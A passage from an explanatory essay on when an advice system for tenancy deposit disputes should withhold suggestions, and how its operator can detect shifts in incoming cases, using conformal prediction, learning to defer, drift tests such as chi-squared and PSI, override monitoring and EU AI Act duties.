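Even if the cases don't change, the 90% is only an average. Suppose 95% of cases are ordinary and their sets include the actual outcome 94% of the time, but the sets for the unusual 5% include it only 14% of the time. The total is still 0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 14% = 90%. An operator who checks only the total would conclude that the system works, even though the sets miss the actual outcome in 86% of the unusual cases.

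*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found this pattern in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. The forecasts met the target on average because they exceeded it for patients who were easy to predict and missed it for those at high risk.

The standard remedy is a separate cut-off for each group. Suppose the operator sets aside 99 disputes with a signed inventory and photographs, of which tenants won 15. The 90th smallest score is 0.85, so both outcomes pass the cut-off and the system withholds its suggestion in every such dispute. This is correct for a 90% standard, because "landlord" is right in only 85% of these disputes.

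Separate cut-offs require the operator to name the groups beforehand and record which cases belong to each. They also require enough cases in each group. If the record had a field for burst pipes and the operator held back all eight such disputes, a 90% guarantee would require the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist. The procedure would then let every outcome pass, so the system would always abstain in burst-pipe disputes until it had more of them. In the Alzheimer's study, a more elaborate remedy worked for most high-risk groups but not for the rarest, which had fewer than 20 held-back patients.

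You et al. tried separate cut-offs for intensive-care patients with and without a particular measurement on file, using records from 82 hospitals and from several care units at another. In the combined data, this typically brought the worst-served group about two percentage points closer to the target. When they examined the 82 hospitals separately, the benefit shrank for all three models and became a loss for one, partly because combining the data can let a shortfall at one hospital cancel an excess at another.

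### Corrections for a known change

When only the mix of facts has changed, the operator can reweight the held-back cases. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each case by how common its facts are now, divided by how common they were before. In the earlier example of the letting agent that closed, a dispute with a signed inventory and photographs would count a quarter as much as before, and one with an unsigned inventory would count double. The operator needs to know the new mix, which new files show before anyone decides them. The correction also requires that the same facts still lead to the same outcomes, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains.

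If the mix of outcomes has changed, the operator can weight the held-back cases by outcome instead. If half of the disputes landlords would have won disappear, each held-back landlord win should count half as much as a tenant win. But the operator has to know the new mix of outcomes before the new cases end. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) suggests estimating it from recent patient records or collecting a fresh set of cases.

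If the same facts now lead to a different outcome, neither kind of weighting helps, and the operator needs new decisions. Weighting for the change in inputs also didn't close the gap in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer. The sets were meant to include the right subtype 95% of the time, but did so only 78–85% of the time on patients from another source.

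### Who benefits from abstention

Withholding suggestions can widen the gap in accuracy between groups. In the deposit record, it raises the system's accuracy from 79% to 87% but doesn't improve accuracy for the tenants with burst pipes.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that average accuracy on five sets of images and texts always rose as models withheld more answers, but the groups with the lowest accuracy usually gained less than the others. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, withholding half of the answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. In a test of identifying hair colour from photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell, because the model's most confident answers for that group were more likely to be wrong than its less confident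 ones.

The cause was often a shortcut the model had learned. One model was trained to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this fluid with a tube, so the model could learn to look for the tube and fail on patients who had fluid but no tube yet. Those patients most need the diagnosis, and a confidence threshold won't help them if the model predicts with high confidence that they have no fluid. Jones and colleagues reduced the accuracy gaps between groups by training models to be about equally accurate in every group before letting them abstain. This method requires knowing each case's group during training.

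### Learning to defer

Chow's rule compares the chance of an error with a fixed cost of review, but adjudicators may do better on some kinds of case than on others. In *learning to defer*, the developer also models the person's accuracy. If the two kinds of error cost the same and review time is ignored, the system should pass a case to the person when

P(person is right | *x*) > P(suggestion is right | *x*)

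Suppose the suggestion and the adjudicators are each right in 60% of disputes over unsigned inventories, because the law is one on which adjudicators disagree. In disputes with a signed inventory and photographs, the suggestion is right 85% of the time, but adjudicators who ask about the cause of the damage are right 95% of the time. A confidence threshold would withhold the suggestion for unsigned inventories, where adjudicators do no better than it does, while learning to defer would withhold it for signed ones, where they do better. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a method for training the suggestion and the choice to defer together, so that the system adapts to a particular expert.

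That method needs examples of the expert's decisions along with the right answers, but the deposit record has only the decisions. If those decisions were used as the right answers, adjudicators would always be right, and the system would learn to defer every time. The operator would first need experts to decide a sample of cases again, and would have to repeat this when the staff changed. The assumption that people do better on the cases they receive also needs testing, since most of the bail judges described earlier lost accuracy when they overrode the algorithm.

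De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a version of withholding for records that include events after the decision. The system gives no suggestion where experts seem to agree consistently, and the developer trains it to specialise in the remaining cases. A system trained on past decisions would normally make suggestions where past decision-makers agreed and withhold them where they disagreed, because it is most confident where they agreed.

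### Rules fixed beforehand

An operator can also set *eligibility rules* in advance, such as the American Arbitration Association's limits on its AI arbitrator. These rules can depend on the type of dispute, the applicable law or the number of parties. Because they don't depend on the model's confidence, they exclude an ineligible case even when the model is wrong with high confidence.

Eligibility rules are most useful for changes that the system's input doesn't show. When a new rule on evidence takes effect, the operator can exclude the affected tenancies the same day, whereas conformal prediction would need some disputes to be decided under the new rule before it could adjust.

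A rule can even cover a fact that has no field, if someone asks about it. Suppose the operator asks every tenant about other causes of the damage, as suggested earlier, and withholds the suggestion if they report one. If 40 of the 400 tenants facing a signed inventory report another cause, including seven of the eight with burst pipes, adjudicators decide 40 disputes unaided, including seven that the system would have got wrong, whereas a confidence threshold would have withheld the suggestion in all 400.

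But someone has to think of each exclusion rule, and a broad rule also keeps out easy cases. For example, a rule against disputes with three parties would exclude one in which the third party admits causing the damage. Parties may also learn how to describe a dispute so that it qualifies. Rules and thresholds work best together, with the rules applied first and the threshold set on the disputes that remain. The operator can test the rules on old cases by comparing the system's error rate on the disputes they admit with its error rate on those they exclude.

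### What to show the adjudicator

An adjudicator who gets no suggestion needs to know why. If the display says "Past decisions on unsigned inventories are divided", she knows to weigh the evidence closely and perhaps to ask colleagues how they read the law. If it says "The record has no claims above £3,000", she knows that searching for similar cases won't help much. If it says "This tenancy began after the rule changed", she knows to start from the new rule. A display that said only "low confidence" would hide these differences.

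The display shouldn't show a withheld suggestion in another form, such as "tenant, 60%", because the adjudicator may anchor on it as she would on any other suggestion. Saka recommends showing the possible outcomes and the facts for and against each, instead of just a score. The evidence for this is limited. Saka cites an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with sets of a fixed size, but also a warning from Hullman and colleagues that the benefit depends on how a system presents the sets and what else the person knows.

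Withholding doubtful suggestions may also change how adjudicators treat the rest. An adjudicator could reasonably assume that the suggestions still shown have passed a check, and read those files less carefully. Those files would include all eight burst-pipe disputes. The operator could state next to each suggestion what the system compared, for example "based only on the landlord's evidence of the flat's condition", so that an adjudicator who reads about a burst pipe can see that the 85% doesn't reflect it.

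## How can an operator tell that incoming cases have changed?

If landlords without an inventory used to bring 30% of disputes and now bring 40%, an operator can see the change by comparing a few hundred recent disputes with the record. Checks on single files will miss it, because a landlord without an inventory is not unusual. Operators can monitor the facts of incoming cases, the system's suggestions, and the results, meaning what adjudicators and appeal bodies do afterwards.

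### A test on 500 new disputes

In the original record, 300 of the 1,000 landlords had no inventory. Of the next 500 landlords, 200 have none. A *two-sample test* calculates how likely a difference at least this large would be if both groups came from the same mix of disputes. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), which compares ways to detect shifts, gives the formula for the chi-squared test, a two-sample test suited to facts that fall into categories.

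Across both groups, 500 of the 1,500 landlords, or one in three, had no inventory. If the mix hadn't changed, the share in each group would be close to that. The table shows the actual numbers, with the expected numbers in brackets.

| | No inventory | Some inventory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 300 (333.3) | 700 (666.7) | 1,000 |
| New disputes | 200 (166.7) | 300 (333.3) | 500 |

The test adds up the differences, each squared and divided by the expected number:

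*X*² = Σ (actual − expected)² / expected = 3.3 + 1.7 + 6.7 + 3.3 = 15

If the mix were unchanged, chance would produce a total of 15 or more about once in 9,000 comparisons, so the mix has almost certainly changed. If there were only 50 new disputes and 20 lacked an inventory, the share would still be 40%, but the total would be 2.2. Chance alone would produce a total at least that large about 13% of the time, so the operator couldn't yet tell whether the mix had changed.

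### Real changes that do no harm

The test can't show whether the change matters. If the other landlords' evidence falls into the same proportions as before and adjudicators decide each kind of dispute as before, the system's accuracy rises from 79% to about 81%, because it is right most often when there is no inventory. Rabanser and colleagues found a similarly harmless difference in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The test images differed detectably from the training images, partly because the sixes sat at a slightly different angle.

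The same 40% could have a worse cause, such as a new online form that puts the upload box on a second page, where many landlords miss it. Some of the 200 would then have an inventory that never reached the file, and the system's 10% would be too low for them. Both causes would produce the same test result, so someone has to find out why the number rose.

To check whether a change is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the operator train a second model to tell new cases from old ones. Experts then decide the new cases that this model identifies most confidently. If the system's suggestions are often wrong on those cases, the change is harmful. This takes far fewer expert decisions than checking every new case.

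Some operators measure how large a change is instead of how surprising. The *population stability index* (PSI), which lenders use in credit scoring, is

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The population stability index (PSI) for the three kinds of evidence in the deposit record is 0.04, far below the usual alarm level of 0.2. An operator who relied on PSI would therefore get no alarm about a change that, according to the chi-squared test, is almost certainly real. The two results are compatible because PSI measures the size of a change, and a small change can still be real.

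PSI also raises false alarms when there are too few cases. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard dataset about adults' incomes, with no change in the data. At 50 cases a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days, and at 200 a day it did so on fewer than two. This is probably because Singh sorted each field into ten bands, and chance alone then gives an average PSI of about 0.18 in a batch of 50. With 14 fields, at least one will pass 0.2 nearly every day.

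Any test produces false alarms if the operator runs it often enough. An operator who tests ten unrelated fields every month, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, will get at least one false alarm in 40% of months. The standard remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests, but causes the tests to miss more small changes. Singh reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed results show the same number of false alarms with and without it.

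No setting avoids the trade-off between false alarms and missed changes. *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS)* (2026) compares detectors on sensor data. One detector raised 30 false alarms on one dataset but missed 1,465 changes. Another detector missed 25 changes but raised 1,650 false alarms.

### Watching the suggestions

The operator can test the system's outputs instead of every input field. After the rise in missing inventories, the deposit system suggests "landlord" in 34% of disputes, down from 40%. Testing outputs ignores changes in facts that the model doesn't use, and it is practical when the input is a hundred pages of correspondence.

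It was also the best method overall in experiments by Rabanser and colleagues. They distorted images or removed some of one type, then tested the outputs of an image classifier. The method detected 47% of the shifts with 100 new images and 70% with 1,000. When a shift affected only a tenth of the images, the detection rate with 1,000 images was 54%. The study covered only images.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried the approach on a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records from seven Toronto hospitals. When two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, the detector found no shift in the model's outputs. It also found none across the months of the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but with a moving 14-day window it found one in April 2020, during the first wave. A long window can average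 out a brief change, while a short one contains fewer cases and so misses smaller changes.

The Toronto study simulated its monitoring on past data, but in a system already in use, nurses noticed the change first. Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before a hospital's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after its nurses complained. The study didn't measure whether the extra alerts were right. Some may well have been, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and their remaining patients were sicker.

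Suggestions can also look stable while their accuracy falls. A US Veterans Health Administration tool estimates each veteran's risk of dying or being hospitalized within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the tool's formula to more than five million veterans a year.

| Year of the estimate | 2016 | 2020 |
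|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Veterans who died or went into hospital | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| The same, among those rated high-risk | 18.3% | 14.3% |

An operator who watched the average prediction would have seen no difference between the two years. The number of high-risk ratings couldn't have shown a change either, because the study, like several of the agency's offices, counted the top tenth of scores as high-risk every year. Yet the 2020 estimates produced about 18,000 more false alarms.

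A test on the inputs would have detected a change, since 19 of the tool's variables had shifted markedly, including measures of office visits and hospital stays, but it would not have identified the problem. When Kolla and colleagues retrained the tool without the variables they suspected, its performance drifted just as much. The tool still rated as high-risk about 48% of the veterans who went on to die or enter hospital, so it ranked people roughly as well as before. Precision fell mainly because the outcome had become rarer, which an operator could detect only by counting outcomes.

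Some newer methods try to raise an alarm only for harmful changes, without waiting for outcomes. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, do this by checking how much models disagree about the new cases. Such a method can't detect a new rule that changes the outcome while the facts stay the same, because every model learned the old rule from the same record.

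The one advantage of monitoring suggestions over monitoring facts is that it can reveal changes in the system itself. If a supplier replaces the language model behind the system, the suggestions can change even though the disputes haven't. An operator can check for this by running the same hundred old files through the system after every update.

### Overrides and appeals

Under the new rule, landlords with an unsigned inventory win 70% of their disputes, up from 40%. At first, the facts of incoming disputes and the system's suggestions stay the same, so the operator can see the rule's effect only in the decisions.

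An operator can detect a change quickly from overrides if adjudicators make up their own minds. They used to override the suggestion in about 8 of every 20 disputes over unsigned inventories, and now override it in about 14. If the old rate still held, 20 disputes would produce at least 14 overrides less than 1% of the time. Twenty such disputes arrive within about the first 67 disputes of all kinds, whereas retraining on the growing record would take 500 disputes to change the suggestion.

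The more adjudicators tend to follow the system, the less useful overrides are for detecting a change. At a follow rate of 80%, the new rule raises overrides only from 8% to 14% of these disputes. That is about one more override in every 20 disputes, which an operator would be unlikely to notice.

A low override rate may mean that the suggestions are good or that nobody is checking them. To help tell which, an operator can have the system store suggestions for disputes that adjudicators decide without seeing one, then compare those suggestions with the decisions. If adjudicators override 5% of the suggestions they see but disagree with 21% of those they don't see, the suggestions are changing their decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a review of how hospitals should govern such tools, recommends tracking how long users take to respond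 as well as how often they override. An adjudicator who approves a long file within a minute probably hasn't read it. A rise in overrides doesn't necessarily mean that the cases have changed, because a new adjudicator with different habits can also cause one.

Appeals give better evidence about individual mistakes, but they can take months and, as the complaint against UnitedHealth alleges, may be very rare. They may also come mostly from one side. If landlords have lawyers and tenants don't, reversals will mainly reveal mistakes against landlords, even if most mistakes hurt tenants.

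In the hard winter with many burst pipes, the recorded facts and the suggestions stay the same, so only overrides and reversals could reveal the change. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes the same difficulty in medicine, where a tool may be used on more patients of a kind it handles badly, but nobody has recorded what distinguishes them. Comparing recent disputes with older ones won't reveal a mistake that adjudicators have always made, such as overlooking wear and tear. To find it, experts have to decide a sample of disputes again.

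### Events that should suspend suggestions

Operators often hear about a change before any case reflects it. A statute takes effect on a known date, and an institution knows when it plans to introduce a new form. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* points out that hospitals can use such knowledge to adjust a model before a shift disrupts it. The Veterans Health Administration's tool showed no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, but it did drift with the pandemic, an event that was obvious without a statistical test.

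The operator of the deposit system could therefore agree on a list of events that automatically suspend suggestions in the disputes they affect.

| Event | Suspend suggestions for | Check before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| A statute on unsigned inventories | Tenancies under the new statute with an unsigned inventory | Which past decisions depend on the old rule |
| A leading judgment on wear and tear | Disputes over worn items | Whether past adjudicators asked the question it requires |
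| A new claim form | Every dispute filed on it | Whether each field still records the same fact |
| The scheme opens to student halls | Disputes from halls | Whether they end as similar disputes over flats do |

During the suspension, the system can keep producing suggestions that only the operator sees. The healthcare roadmap calls this a *silent trial* and recommends it before a tool first goes live. In the first 20 disputes involving unsigned inventories, the operator would see about 14 mismatches. Because adjudicators haven't seen the suggestions, a high follow rate can't hide the problem.

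A suspension that covers every unsigned inventory slows adjudicators down, because they must decide three disputes in ten unaided. Someone also has to spot the event that calls for a suspension. This is easy for a statute, but lawyers may take months to agree that a judgment has changed the law. Gradual changes have no such event. If tenants slowly start filming their flats when they move in, only comparing new cases with the record will show it.

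### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of this monitoring for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas including justice, migration and essential services. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the pricing of life and health insurance as an example from essential services. The justice entry covers tools that help judges interpret facts and apply the law, and similar tools in alternative dispute resolution, so it can apply to arbitration bodies too. It is less clear whether the list covers an insurer's tool for deciding claims.

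The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, but leaving the decision to a person doesn't by itself take a system off the list. The law firm Cuatrecasas highlights this point from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard its output. Under Article 15, the developers of a system that keeps learning after release must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. It isn't clear whether this covers a model that an operator retrains once a year. Article 26 requires institutions that use a system to monitor it, and Article 72 requires its provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life.

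These articles don't prescribe a test or an alarm level. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, requires the European Commission to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use on the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private arbitration body that starts using a system before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore stay outside these rules indefinitely.
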